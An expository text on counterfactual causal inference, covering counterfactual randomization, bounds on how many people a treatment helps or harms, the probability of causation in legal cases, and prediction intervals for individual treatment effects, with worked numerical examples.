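The invented drug from the previous section, which saves resistant patients and kills everyone else, shows how the procedure works. The doctor first examines each patient and writes down whether she would prescribe the drug. A lottery then decides who gets it, whatever the note says. Finally, someone records who survives and sorts the results by the doctor's note. With a very large number of patients, the results would be:

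| Doctor's note | Share of patients | Survive with the drug | Survive without it | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would prescribe | 29% | 74% | 60% | +14 points |
| Would not prescribe | 71% | 5% | 32% | −27 points |
| All patients | 100% | 25% | 40% | −15 points |

An ordinary trial gives only the bottom row, which makes the drug look like a mistake. The top row gives the effect of treatment on the treated:

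$$E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = 1]$$

Here X is the doctor's own choice. The 60% is counterfactual because it is the survival rate without the drug among patients the doctor would have given it to. The experiment measures this rate by withholding the drug from some of those patients.

With only two treatments, this particular figure doesn't strictly need the new procedure. Ordinary records give the untreated survival rate among patients whose doctors withheld the drug (32%), and a trial gives the rate for everyone (40%). The rate for the remaining patients follows by subtraction:

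$$\frac{0.40 - 0.71 \times 0.32}{0.29} \approx 0.60$$

With three treatments, as in the casino example, the same subtraction leaves two unknowns, so the records and the trial together no longer determine the answer. A casino inspector could instead ask each customer which machine they want and then assign one by lottery. Customers who asked for machine 2 but were assigned machine 0 would win 60% of the time.

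The procedure works only if asking about the choice doesn't change it. A doctor who knows that a lottery will overrule her may think less carefully and so record a different choice from the one she would make in ordinary practice. Raghavan and Bareinboim assume that taking a measurement doesn't disturb the unit's other mechanisms.

Not everyone would call this a counterfactual measurement. In Wu and Wang's classification, the doctor's note is a fact recorded before treatment, like blood pressure, and the first two rows of the table are subgroup average effects. Raghavan and Bareinboim place the quantity on the imagining level because it combines one choice with the outcome of a different choice.

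The experiment can't record anything that depends on both outcomes. By the previous section's calculation, 2% of the patients who died without the drug would have lived on it. Checking this figure would require rerunning the survival mechanism with the drug for patients who have already died without it.

### Changing what one mechanism receives

The other form of counterfactual randomization leaves the unit's treatment alone and changes only the version of it that reaches one later mechanism. Raghavan and Bareinboim illustrate it with software that issues speeding tickets from traffic-camera footage. Auditors worry that the software penalizes certain car colours. Colour could affect tickets because the software responds to it, or because pedestrians and other drivers react to a red car in a way that changes its speed.

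Let X be the car's colour, Z whether the car was speeding, and Y whether the software issued a ticket. The auditors want the natural direct effect:

$$P(Y_{X=\text{red},\,Z_{X=\text{blue}}}=1) - P(Y_{X=\text{blue}}=1)$$

The first term is the ticket rate if the software detected red cars but people drove them as they would have driven blue ones. The second is the ordinary ticket rate for blue cars. The auditors can measure the second term by lending drivers cars of random colours, but this doesn't measure the first, because drivers given red cars also drive as people do in red cars. Comparing red and blue cars that went equally fast doesn't help either, because obstacles such as traffic cones affect both the driving and the software's decision. A red car and a blue car at the same speed may therefore have been on different kinds of road.

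The auditors can get around this because colour reaches the software only as pixel values, which we can call W. They take footage of blue cars, recolour the cars red and run the software on the edited clips. The speed in each clip is still the speed of a blue car. Their calculation goes as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
P(Y_{W=\text{red}} \mid X=\text{blue}) &= P(Y_{W=\text{red},\,Z_{X=\text{blue}}} \mid X=\text{blue})\\
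&= P(Y_{X=\text{red},\,Z_{X=\text{blue}}} \mid X=\text{blue})\\
&= P(Y_{X=\text{red},\,Z_{X=\text{blue}}})
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because these cars were blue, so the recorded speed is the blue-car speed. The second holds if red pixels affect the software exactly as a red car would. The third holds because, in the auditors' diagram, nothing hidden influences both a car's colour and the other variables, so the drivers of blue cars are a fair sample of all drivers.

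Suppose the software tickets 10% of blue cars, 14% of the same cars recoloured red, and 17% of cars that really are red. The direct effect of colour is then 4 percentage points of the 7-point gap, and the other 3 come from differences in driving.

The same trick can put one unit under two conditions at once, as long as the conditions reach different mechanisms. Raghavan and Bareinboim describe a college that screens applications with two programs, one for admission and one for a scholarship. Applicants' names signal their race, and the college can put a different name on each program's copy of an application. It can therefore sample how one application fares when its name signals one race for admission and another for the scholarship.

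If a candidate is good enough for admission but doesn't get the scholarship, the college wants it to be true that the candidate would also not have gotten it if they were of another race. In 1,000 simulations, nearly half of the programs trained with a penalty based on ordinary experiments broke this requirement by more than five percentage points. When the penalty used the counterfactual measure instead, nearly all of them met it.

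### A test on the causal diagram

Raghavan and Bareinboim give a general rule for which distributions are within reach. Write down every outcome that the distribution mentions, then add every variable in the diagram that helps to produce those outcomes, and note the condition under which each one has to occur. If the same variable appears under two different conditions, no experiment can draw a sample. If none does, an experiment can, at least in principle. In symbols, $An(W_\star)$ is the full list for a set of potential outcomes $W_\star$, and

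$$P(W_\star) \text{ is realizable} \iff \text{no } W_t, W_s \in An(W_\star) \text{ have } t \neq s$$

In the table, X is the treatment, and an arrow means that one variable directly affects another.

| What one unit has to show | Diagram | Conflict | Within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own choice, and its outcome under x | X → Y | None | Yes |
| Its own choice, the outcome of that choice, and its outcome under x | X → Y | Y is needed twice | No |
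| Outcome Y under x, and a different outcome Z under x′ | X → Y, X → Z | None | Yes |
| The same two outcomes | X → A, A → Y, A → Z | A is needed under both x and x′ | No |
| Y(1) and Y(0) | Any in which X affects Y | Y is needed twice | No |

The third and fourth rows list the same quantity but have opposite answers, so the formula alone doesn't determine whether the quantity can be measured directly. The college's experiment belongs to the third row. If a single program first summarized each application and both screening programs read the summary, the experiment would belong to the fourth. The summarizing program would receive only one name for each application, and the college couldn't get around this by changing a later step.

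The rule assumes that the experimenter can separately change what each variable passes on to each of the variables it directly affects. Few experimenters can do this. For the rest, the paper gives an algorithm that takes the diagram and a list of feasible actions and returns a sample exactly when those actions allow one. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) uses this algorithm to sort five candidate pieces of information for a study of physical activity and diabetes. Four are trials that researchers could run. The fifth is the probability that activity is both necessary and sufficient for the disease, which involves both of a person's potential outcomes. No trial can measure this probability, so the paper lists it as an assumption that researchers may choose to make.

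### Four ways to choose

Counterfactual data can also improve decisions. Raghavan and Bareinboim show this with a simulated bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. In the simulation, a social media user chooses each evening whether to log in on her desktop or her phone, and she succeeds if she stays within her own time limit. The company tracks whether she is tired, distracted or hungry, predicts which device she will pick, and tailors its notifications to keep her online.

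An earlier version of the paper, Raghavan and Bareinboim's *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making* (2024), gives the full model behind the payoffs. She is hungry on half of all evenings. When she isn't hungry, she succeeds 55% of the time if she follows her inclination and 85% if she does the opposite. When she is hungry, the figures are 75% and 65%, respectively. She doesn't know that hunger matters, but it determines which ads she sees if she logs in on the desktop. They are for food delivery when she is hungry and for a streaming service when she isn't.

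| Strategy | What it uses | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Do what she feels like | Nothing beyond her usual behaviour | 0.65 |
| Choose at random, or always use the same device | An ordinary experiment | 0.70 |
| Note her inclination, then do the opposite | Her inclination, plus an experiment on the device she uses | 0.75 |
| Note her inclination, log in briefly to see the ads, then decide | Her inclination, the ads, and separate experiments on the login and on the device she uses | 0.80 |

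Choosing at random works better than following her habits because the company can't predict her choice. Doing the opposite of what she is inclined to do works better still, because the company's predictions then work to her advantage. With the last strategy, she reaches 0.80 by going against her inclination only when the ads show that she isn't hungry.

Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that no feasible strategy does better in bandit problems with this general structure. A feasible strategy cannot use more detailed information, such as which ads she would have seen on each device the same evening, because collecting it would take two passes through the mechanism that picks the ads.

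Even the last strategy relies on subgroup averages. When she succeeds on a particular evening, she still can't tell whether she would have succeeded on the other device.

### Where exact answers end

Researchers who can collect some counterfactual data may be able to calculate other counterfactual quantities from them. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an algorithm that takes a causal diagram and any collection of feasible experiments, including the new kind, and either returns a formula for the desired quantity or shows that none exists. For example, researchers can calculate the natural direct effect of car colour from the new data but not from ordinary experiments. In a simulated version of the speeding-ticket example, ordinary data gave only a range for the rate at which the software would ticket recoloured cars, while the counterfactual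 data gave the true value, 0.686.

They also prove that a distribution that fails the diagram test can't be calculated exactly from experiments that pass it, whatever the diagram. At the lower levels, by contrast, the right diagram sometimes lets researchers calculate the result of an experiment from passive records alone. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem compared counterfactuals with ordinary experiments, whereas this result compares them with the best experiments that the one-pass premise allows.

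The quantities that cannot be measured directly include the probability that Joe, who took the treatment and died, would have lived without it. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) considers a treated patient who recovers, and concludes that judgements about what would have happened without treatment rest "on conviction, on choices".

The limit applies when every combination of recorded values has some chance of occurring and the researchers assume nothing about the equations beyond the diagram. Each exception in the previous section breaks one of these conditions. If no untreated patient ever survives, one combination never occurs. If we assume that a drug harms nobody, we go beyond the diagram. Even when both conditions hold, counterfactual data can narrow the range of possible values.

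### A correct diagram and a clean swap

All of these results depend on the diagram being correct, which Raghavan and Bareinboim list as their first limitation. An experimenter who overlooks a shared intermediate step, like the program that summarizes applications, will think a distribution can be measured directly when it can't. The third line of the speeding-ticket calculation also depends on the diagram. If something hidden influenced both the choice of car colour and the tickets, drivers of blue cars would no longer be a fair sample, which is one reason to assign the cars by lottery.

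The swap also requires that the pixels determine the car's colour and that the software respond to nothing in the edit except the colour. The 2024 version suggests changing each car to another colour and back again, then checking that the software's decision stays the same. This would catch a tool that leaves permanent traces. It could miss a tool that produces a slightly unnatural red, because the red disappears when the auditors change the car back to blue.

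Names are harder to swap cleanly than colours, because a name can suggest an applicant's social class as well as their race. The paper calls its assumptions about names strong and says they are easier to defend when applications are highly standardized. If a trait such as gender shows up in several details of an application, the experimenter has to change all of them together.

In many settings, experimenters have nothing to swap and cannot record a choice before overriding it. A counterfactual can have a precise mathematical definition even when no experiment measures it, so Park and Lee (2026), who extend the bandit methods in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, explicitly state the required experimental abilities.

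The check on the recoloured footage involves running the same clip through the software twice, which the one-pass premise rules out for a patient. The premise doesn't apply to simulators and openly available language models either, because anyone who has the program can restore its exact starting state, including its random draws, change one input and run it again. Both potential outcomes of one unit can then be recorded.

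## What can data from many people reveal about individual effects?

We cannot return a patient to the same starting state and try the other treatment, so evidence about the outcome we did not observe has to come from other people. A randomized trial gives a survival rate for each of its two arms. These rates seldom determine exactly how many people a drug helps or harms, but they always narrow the possible answers, occasionally to one.

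### From two survival rates to a range

In the trials of populations A and B, 60% of patients survived with the drug and 40% without it. Call these rates p₁ and p₀, and let t be the share of patients who survive either way. Subtracting t from each rate leaves the share helped and the share harmed, so Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, can write all the response types in terms of this one unknown:

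$$\text{helped} = p_1 - t \qquad \text{harmed} = p_0 - t \qquad \text{die either way} = 1 - p_1 - p_0 + t$$

No share can be negative. So t can't exceed 40%, or the share harmed would fall below zero, and it can't be less than p₁ + p₀ − 1, which is 0% here. Putting these two extremes into the formulas gives the bounds:

$$\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0) \;\le\; \text{helped} \;\le\; \min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)$$

$$\max(0,\; p_0 - p_1) \;\le\; \text{harmed} \;\le\; \min(p_0,\; 1 - p_1)$$

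The drug therefore helps between 20% and 60% of patients and harms between 0% and 40%. The share helped is always 20 percentage points larger than the share harmed. Population A, where the drug harms nobody, is at the bottom of both ranges, and Population B, where it helps 50% and harms 30%, is nearer the top. Statisticians call these bounds sharp because every value inside them is consistent with the trial. Only further data or assumptions can narrow them.

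A drug can't kill more people than die while taking it, and it can't kill people who would have died anyway. If 98% of patients survive untreated and 99% survive treated, the drug kills at most 1% of patients. The range of possible harm is widest when both survival rates are one half, as in Pearl's two models, where the treatment might harm nobody or half of all patients.

### Splitting the population

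Information about patients before treatment can narrow the range a great deal. Suppose half the patients are frail and half are robust. No frail patient survives without the drug, and 40% survive with it. Among robust patients, 80% survive with or without the drug. Overall survival is still 40% without the drug and 60% with it, but we can now apply the bounds within each group and average the results.

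| Patients | Survive untreated | Survive treated | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail (half) | 0% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Robust (half) | 80% | 80% | 0% to 20% | 0% to 20% |
| Everyone, from the two groups | 40% | 60% | 20% to 30% | 0% to 10% |
| Everyone, without the split | 40% | 60% | 20% to 60% | 0% to 40% |

The drug can't kill a frail patient, because none would have lived without it. It can't kill more than 20% of robust patients, because only 20% die while taking it. So it harms at most 10% of the whole population. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that this procedure gives the sharp bounds for any set of recorded characteristics W:

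$$E[\max(0,\; p_0(W) - p_1(W))] \;\le\; \text{harmed} \;\le\; E[\min(p_0(W),\; 1 - p_1(W))]$$

Here p₁(W) and p₀(W) are the survival rates among patients with characteristics W. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) shows that splitting patients into two groups is enough to reach either end of this range. The best split for the upper end puts patients whose two survival rates add up to less than 100% in one group and everyone else in the other, as the split into frail and robust does. A researcher has to estimate both rates well for every kind of patient to know which group each patient belongs in.

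Splitting people into subgroups can also prove that a treatment harms somebody. If the treatment's average effect is negative in some subgroup, the lower bound on harm is above zero, even if the average effect is positive overall. Kallus found this in data from a French experiment on unemployed people, who received standard benefits, publicly run counselling or privately run counselling. The outcome was whether they found work within six months. Switching from private to public counselling would have slightly raised the share who found work, so the overall figures were compatible with no harm. After Kallus accounted for people's characteristics, the lower bound on harm was above zero, and so was its confidence limit. Some people who would have found work with private counselling would have stayed unemployed with public counselling. The data can't identify these people, so Kallus suggests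 starting with the subgroups in which the average effect is negative.

### When the range closes to a point

Kallus also proves that the share harmed is identified exactly when, for practically every kind of patient, the outcome is certain in at least one of the two arms. The frail patients meet this condition because they all die without the drug. The robust patients do not, because their outcome is uncertain in both arms.

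For the frail patients, the trial reveals the drug's effect on each person who took it. All the frail patients who went without it died, so the drug saved those who took it and lived, and made no difference to those who took it and died. The drug would also have saved 40% of the frail patients who went without it, but we don't know which ones, because nothing in their records distinguishes them from the rest. So even when a trial determines the exact share of people a drug helps, it may not determine whom it would have helped.

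Conversely, if every untreated patient of some kind survives, the treatment killed any such patient who died after getting it. A trial can show at most that the survival rate without treatment is close to 0% or 100%, but that still makes such conclusions nearly certain.

### Testing for no effect on anyone

R. A. Fisher's approach doesn't try to estimate how many people a treatment affects. It starts from the hypothesis that the treatment affects nobody:

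$$Y_i(1) = Y_i(0) \quad \text{for every unit } i$$

Fisher's sharp null hypothesis is that the treatment has no effect on any individual. It is called "sharp" because it specifies every missing outcome. If it is true, each of van Buuren's eight surgery patients would have lived exactly as long after the other operation. The recorded survival times (14, 0, 1, 5, 6, 6, 8 and 8 years) would have been the same whichever three patients got the new surgery, and only the division into groups would have changed.

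If the surgery affects nobody, we can therefore calculate the difference between the two groups in each of the 56 possible draws of the lottery. In the actual draw, patients who had the new surgery lived 1.6 years less on average. Under this hypothesis, the groups differ by at least that much, in one direction or the other, in 43 of the 56 draws, so the observed difference is no evidence against it. But the hypothesis is false, since the surgery changes how long all eight patients live. Failing to reject it shows only that the experiment was too small, or the effects too mixed, for the test to detect them.

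Rejecting the hypothesis that a drug affected nobody shows that it changed the outcome for at least some participants, but not which ones or how many. In the trial with a thousand patients per arm, 600 treated and 400 untreated patients survive. If the drug affected nobody, the same 1,000 people would have survived whichever arm they were in, and random assignment alone would have had to put 600 of them in the treated arm. The chance of a split this uneven is far below one in a billion, so we can reject the hypothesis.

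We can also reject the hypothesis that an exposure affects nobody even if it affects very few people. Suppose an exposure raises the risk of an illness from 2% to 3%. In a large enough trial, we would reject that hypothesis. But the exposure affects only people who would fall ill under one condition and stay well under the other. At most 3% of people fall ill only if exposed, and at most 2% only if unexposed, so at least 95% are unaffected, as Zhang and Richardson's results imply.

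Conversely, the test may miss a treatment that affects everyone. It would miss the one in Pearl's second model, because trials of that treatment look like trials of one that does nothing. Neyman's null hypothesis, that the average effect is zero, is true in that model, although Fisher's is false for every person.

### Was the exposure to blame?

Other questions arise after an outcome has happened. A worker was exposed to a chemical at work and fell ill, and a court has to decide whether the chemical was the cause. The relevant quantity is the probability of necessity, here the chance that an exposed person who fell ill would otherwise have stayed well. If X = 1 means exposed and Y = 1 now means ill, it is

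$$PN = P(Y(0) = 0 \mid X = 1,\; Y = 1)$$

Suppose a study finds that 3% of exposed people fall ill, against 2% of unexposed people. Suppose also that the study is unconfounded, meaning that the two groups would have fared alike under the same conditions, as in a randomized trial. Of 10,000 exposed people, 300 fall ill, and 200 would have fallen ill without the exposure. These figures don't show that the exposure caused exactly 100 of the 300 cases, or that each sick person has a one-in-three chance of being one of the 100.

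That conclusion assumes that the 200 people who would fall ill without the exposure are all among the 300 who fall ill with it. But the exposure may protect some people while making others ill. If it protects 50 of the 200, only 150 people fall ill either way, and the exposure caused the other 150 of the 300 cases. If it protects all 200, it caused all 300 cases. The probability of necessity can therefore be anywhere from one third to 100%, and it exceeds 50% if the exposure protects more than 0.5% of people.

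Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, credit James Robins and Sander Greenland with first deriving the general bounds, which apply to unconfounded studies:

$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{p_1} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)}{p_1}$$

Here p₁ and p₀ are the risks with and without the exposure. When the exposure raises the risk, the lower bound equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR = p₁/p₀ is the relative risk. Epidemiologists often report this number, under names such as "attributable fraction", as the share of cases that the exposure caused. Tian and Pearl object that it equals that share only if there is no confounding and the exposure never protects anyone. Without the second assumption, a form of monotonicity, 1 − 1/RR is only a minimum.

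This matters in civil cases, where plaintiffs typically have to show that the defendant's action more likely than not caused the injury. Tian and Pearl write that courts have often treated a relative risk above 2 as the criterion, citing the epidemiology guide in the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for US judges. A relative risk of 2 makes 1 − 1/RR equal to 50%, so in an unconfounded study a higher value does show that the exposure was more likely than not the cause of a typical case. But a lower value shows only that the study doesn't prove the claim, not that the claim is probably false. With risks of 3% and 2%, the relative risk is 1.5 and the claim would fail under this criterion, although the probability of necessity could be as high as 100%.

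The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark raised a different objection, that a study of many people can't account for everything particular to the plaintiff. Suppose one person in ten carries a gene that makes the chemical more dangerous. Exposed carriers have a 12% risk, and everyone else, including unexposed carriers, has a 2% risk. The overall risks are still 3% and 2%. For a sick carrier, the lower bound is 10/12, or 83%, while for a sick person without the gene it is zero. A court that ignored the gene would assign both a minimum of 33%.

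Tian and Pearl reply that this reasoning has no natural stopping point until the plaintiff is completely described, and the probability would then be either 0 or 1. They think lawmakers meant courts to use the most specific features for which reliable data exist. That seems a reasonable reading of "more likely than not", but it means a new genetic test could reverse a correct verdict without any change in what happened to the plaintiff.

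### A drug on trial

We can learn more about individual effects by combining experimental data with records of what people chose for themselves, even if confounding makes those records misleading on their own. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit. Mr. A took a drug to relieve a symptom and died, and his side sued the manufacturer. The court has results from a randomized trial and records of patients who chose whether to take the drug, half of whom did.

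| Deaths per 1,000 patients | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | 16 | 14 |
| Patients' own choice | 2 | 28 |

The drug looks nearly harmless in the trial. For a participant who took it and died, the lower bound on the probability of necessity is (16 − 14)/16, or 12.5%. The drug appears to save lives in the records of people who chose whether to take it, but the trial and the records together imply that it killed Mr. A.

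Among 2,000 of the patients who chose for themselves, 1,000 took the drug and 2 of them died, while 28 of the 1,000 who went without it died. The trial found that 14 in 1,000 patients die without the drug, so 28 of the 2,000 would have died if none had taken it. The 28 deaths among those who went without the drug already account for that total, so everyone who took it would have lived without it. The drug therefore killed the two patients who took it and died.

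In general, the probability of necessity is at least

$$PN \;\ge\; \frac{P(Y=1) - P(Y(0)=1)}{P(X=1,\; Y=1)} = \frac{0.015 - 0.014}{0.001} = 1$$

The trial gives P(Y(0) = 1), the death rate if nobody takes the drug, and the records give the other two terms. Tian and Pearl explain the result by supposing that terminally ill patients avoid the drug. On that assumption, those who take it would otherwise survive, so any death among them is due to the drug. The same data imply that the drug would have killed between 0.2% and 3.1% of the patients who went without it and survived.

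Tian and Pearl concede that they contrived the numbers, and the conclusion depends heavily on two assumptions.

One assumption is that the rates are exact. If the trial's death rate without the drug were 14.5 per 1,000 instead of 14, then 29 of the 2,000 would have died without the drug. One of the two drug takers who died might then have died anyway, so the lower bound would drop to 50%. At 15 per 1,000, it would be zero. In a trial with 1,000 patients per arm, the standard error of that death rate would be about 3.7 per 1,000, far more than the increase of 1 per 1,000 that reduces the bound to zero. Tian and Pearl give their figures in thousands of deaths, and with a million patients per arm the standard error would be only about 0.12 per 1,000. The case against the manufacturer requires a study of roughly that size.

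The other assumption is that the trial and the records describe the same population, and that the drug has the same effect whether patients choose it or are assigned it at random. If the trial excluded terminally ill patients, it would find too few deaths without the drug, and the formula would attribute too many deaths to the drug. Comparing the two sources can sometimes reveal such a mismatch. If the trial had found only 13 deaths per 1,000 without the drug, then 26 of the 2,000 patients in the records would have died if nobody had taken it. But 28 of the patients who went without it did die, which would contradict the trial.

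In *Probabilities of Causation*, Xie and Li consider data that cover only part of the target population, such as good vaccine data on adults and none on young people. Because adults are part of the whole population, their data narrow the possible range for the share of that population the vaccine helps. The share of young people it helps could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Combining the two kinds of data can also narrow the range for the whole population. Li and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation*, imagine a vaccine trial in which 53% of vaccinated and 48% of unvaccinated people stay free of a virus. The trial alone implies that the vaccine protects between 5% and 52% of people. They then add data on 1,500 people who chose for themselves whether to be vaccinated. Of these, 660 took the vaccine, and only 300 of the 1,500 stayed well. The added data narrows the range to between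 33% and 41%.

The lower end comes from comparing what happened with what would have happened if all 1,500 had taken the vaccine. According to the trial, 795 would then have stayed well, 495 more than actually did. The 660 who were already vaccinated would have fared the same, so the vaccine must protect at least 495 of the others, which is 33% of the 1,500. Li and Pearl conclude that the vaccine is effective. But the same reasoning shows that it harms at least 28% of the population by making them ill. If nobody had taken it, 720 would have stayed well, 420 more than actually did, and the difference must come entirely from people who took it. The minimum share helped means little without the minimum share harmed, which here is always five points lower.

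### Outcomes on a scale

Many outcomes, such as years of life or income, have more than two values. A trial then reveals the whole marginal distribution of each potential outcome but still not how they pair up. We can bound the share of people a treatment harms by picking any threshold y. Everyone whose outcome would be below y with the treatment and above y without it is worse off with the treatment. Trying every threshold and keeping the most informative gives

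$$\max_y\, D(y) \;\le\; P(Y(1) < Y(0)) \;\le\; 1 + \min_y\, D(y), \qquad D(y) = P(Y(1) < y) - P(Y(0) \le y)$$

These are called Makarov bounds. According to *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026), they come from a mathematical result about sums of random quantities, and Fan and Park showed that they are sharp for individual effects and that information about people's characteristics can tighten them. Replacing P(Y(1) < y) with P(Y(1) < y + δ) gives bounds on the share of people whose individual effect is below any chosen δ.

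Suppose that Van Buuren's patients represent eight equally common kinds of patient in a large population. A big trial would then show the outcomes under each surgery, but not which ones belong to the same kind of patient. With the new surgery, patients live 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 or 14 years. With the standard surgery, they live 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 8, 8 or 13 years. Five of the eight kinds live three years or less after the new surgery, and nobody lives less than four years after the standard one, so the new surgery must harm at least five kinds. The upper bound from the same data is six, and the true number is five.

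This also shows how the new surgery affected Joyce, who lived one year after it. Everyone lives at least four years after the standard operation, so the new one shortened her life by at least three years, even though nobody can observe how long she would have lived after the standard one. The inference depends on the four-year minimum holding for every patient, and the hospital couldn't be sure of that from its records of only five patients who had the standard operation.

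*Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of the Treatment Effect* (2024) points out that Makarov bounds are sharp only at one value of δ at a time. For each δ, some pairing of the outcomes reaches the bound, but generally no single pairing reaches it for every δ. A population whose distribution of effects equaled the lower bound at every δ would have the wrong average effect.

Trial data also put limits on how much individual effects can vary. If the standard deviations of the outcomes in the two arms are σ₁ and σ₀, the standard deviation of the individual effects lies between |σ₁ − σ₀| and σ₁ + σ₀. *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed* (2022) tightens these limits for outcomes that can't go above or below certain values. In van Buuren's example, σ₁ is 4.9 years and σ₀ is 2.6, so the standard deviation of the individual effects is between 2.3 and 7.5 years. Because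 the minimum is above zero, the effect can't be the same for everyone. If σ₁ and σ₀ were equal, the effect could be constant but wouldn't have to be, because the range would run from zero to twice their common value.

With the full distributions, we can do slightly better. Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes*, prove that the effects vary least if the patients keep the same rank under both treatments and most if their order reverses. For the eight patients, the standard deviation of the effects is 2.6 years in the first case and 7.0 years in the second. The true value is 2.8 years, but no trial would show that it is near the minimum.

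### Prediction intervals for one person's effect

Doctors and patients may want a range for one person's effect. A 95% prediction interval for the individual effect contains Y(1) − Y(0) for at least 95% of people. A confidence interval for the average effect instead concerns a single number, which a larger sample estimates more precisely.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the individual effect can only be −1, 0 or +1, and Zhang and Richardson show that a trial often can't narrow that range. If the survival rates in both arms are between 5% and 95%, the only 95% prediction interval that is certain to be valid is the one from −1 to +1. The interval has to be valid for every way of pairing the outcomes that fits the trial, since we can't tell which pairing is true. In the trial with rates of 60% and 40%, the drug might help as many as 60% of patients and harm as many as 40%, so the interval must include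 both +1 and −1.

The intervals are also wide for outcomes measured on a scale. Suppose that pupils' test scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 without tutoring and 55 with it, and a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. With 10,000 pupils in each arm, a trial would put the average effect between about 4.7 and 5.3 points. The top 5% of pupils score above 71 with tutoring, and the bottom 5% score below 34 without it. The pupils who would be in the top 5% with tutoring might be the same ones who would be in the bottom 5% without it, in which case tutoring raises their scores by 38 points or more. Or the pupils who would be in the top 5% without tutoring might be in the bottom 5% with it, in which case tutoring lowers their scores by 28 points or more. By Zhang and Richardson's argument, any valid 95% interval for the individual effect must therefore stretch from about −28 to +38,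 however many pupils take part, and even if tutoring adds exactly five points to every pupil's score.

Better predictors narrow the range. If earlier test results cut the unexplained standard deviation from 10 to 5, the same reasoning gives a range of only about −11 to +21. A larger trial with no better information about the pupils wouldn't narrow it.

Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, developed a way to calculate such intervals from real data. For someone who took part in the study, only one outcome is missing. To predict a tutored pupil's score without tutoring, the method proceeds as follows:

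1. Divide the untutored pupils into two groups.
2. Use one group to fit any model that predicts a range of scores from a pupil's characteristics.
3. Check the predicted ranges against the actual scores in the other group, and widen or narrow them all by the same amount until about 95% of those scores fall inside.
4. Predict the tutored pupil's range in the same way, and subtract it from the score the pupil actually got.

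In a randomized trial, the resulting intervals contain at least 95% of the missing scores on average, regardless of sample size or model quality. A bad model only makes the intervals wider. Outside a trial, the method requires that researchers accurately estimate either the chance of treatment or the ranges of outcomes, and that nothing unrecorded influences both the treatment and the outcome. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (2021) extends such intervals to cases where unrecorded influences exist, up to a stated strength.

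For someone who wasn't in the study, both outcomes are missing. The simple approach is to calculate a 97.5% interval for each outcome and subtract one from the other. This is valid but tends to give very wide intervals. Lei and Candès also propose calculating intervals for the participants and then training a model to predict the intervals of new people. One version keeps the formal guarantee, while another gives it up for much shorter intervals, which reached the 95% coverage target in their simulations.

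The guarantee holds on average over people, and Lei and Candès acknowledge that it doesn't imply much about a patient with particular characteristics. If half the people are men and half are women, intervals that are right for all the men and only 90% of the women are right for 95% of people overall. Researchers have proved that, without modelling assumptions, a method can guarantee the stated coverage for every kind of person only if its intervals are uselessly wide.

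The guarantee also doesn't apply to people selected by their outcomes. Suppose again that tutoring adds five points to every score and that the researchers know nothing else about the pupils. They would predict that a tutored pupil would have scored between about 30 and 70 without tutoring. This range is right for 95% of tutored pupils but wrong for everyone who scored above 75, since they would all have scored above 70 without tutoring. A guarantee that holds on average is therefore little use to someone like Joe, who is asking about the patients who took the treatment and died.

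Researchers sometimes use a confidence interval for a subgroup's average effect as if it were a prediction interval for each member's effect. In Lei and Candès's simulations, two popular methods for estimating subgroup effects, causal forests and the X-learner, gave narrow intervals that contained far fewer than 95% of the individual effects. Neither method was designed to cover individual effects.

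Lei and Candès also applied their method to data modelled on the National Study of Learning Mindsets, a large randomized trial of a behavioural intervention. Some intervals lay entirely above zero only when the researchers lowered the coverage below about 75%, and none lay entirely below zero even at 50%. At the usual 95%, every interval included zero, so the method couldn't show whether the intervention had helped any particular person.

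## Does testing the same unit twice solve the problem?

When a condition recurs, one person can try both treatments, so evidence about the missing outcome can come from that same person. Someone with regular headaches can take a painkiller for one headache and a placebo for the next, then compare the results. This method substitutes an outcome from another time for the missing one, and whether this is valid depends on two assumptions.

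### Two conditions for using a unit again

Suppose a researcher leaves a unit untreated on Monday and measures it, then treats it on Tuesday and measures it again. She has recorded the difference on the left, but the individual effect on Tuesday is the difference on the right:

$$Y^{\text{Tue}}(1) - Y^{\text{Mon}}(0) \;\overset{?}{=}\; Y^{\text{Tue}}(1) - Y^{\text{Tue}}(0)$$

Holland gives two conditions under which a pupil's untreated outcome on Monday equals the untreated outcome she would have had on Tuesday. Temporal stability means that the untreated outcome doesn't depend on when it is measured. Causal transience means that Monday's test doesn't affect Tuesday's outcome. The test includes the measurement, since a pupil may learn from sitting an exam.

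Holland's light switch example meets both conditions so well that hardly anyone notices them. He flicks the switch in a dark room and the light comes on. To conclude that the flick caused this, he has to assume that the room would otherwise have stayed dark for another second, and that the dark second beforehand did not affect the bulb. But suppose a timer was due to turn on the light at eight o'clock, and he flicked the switch at exactly eight. He would see the same thing, although the flick made no difference. If he flicked the switch twenty times and the light came on every time, a timer would be a very unlikely explanation. But he still wouldn't have seen the room at eight o'clock with the switch untouched, and would be assuming that this moment was like the other nineteen.

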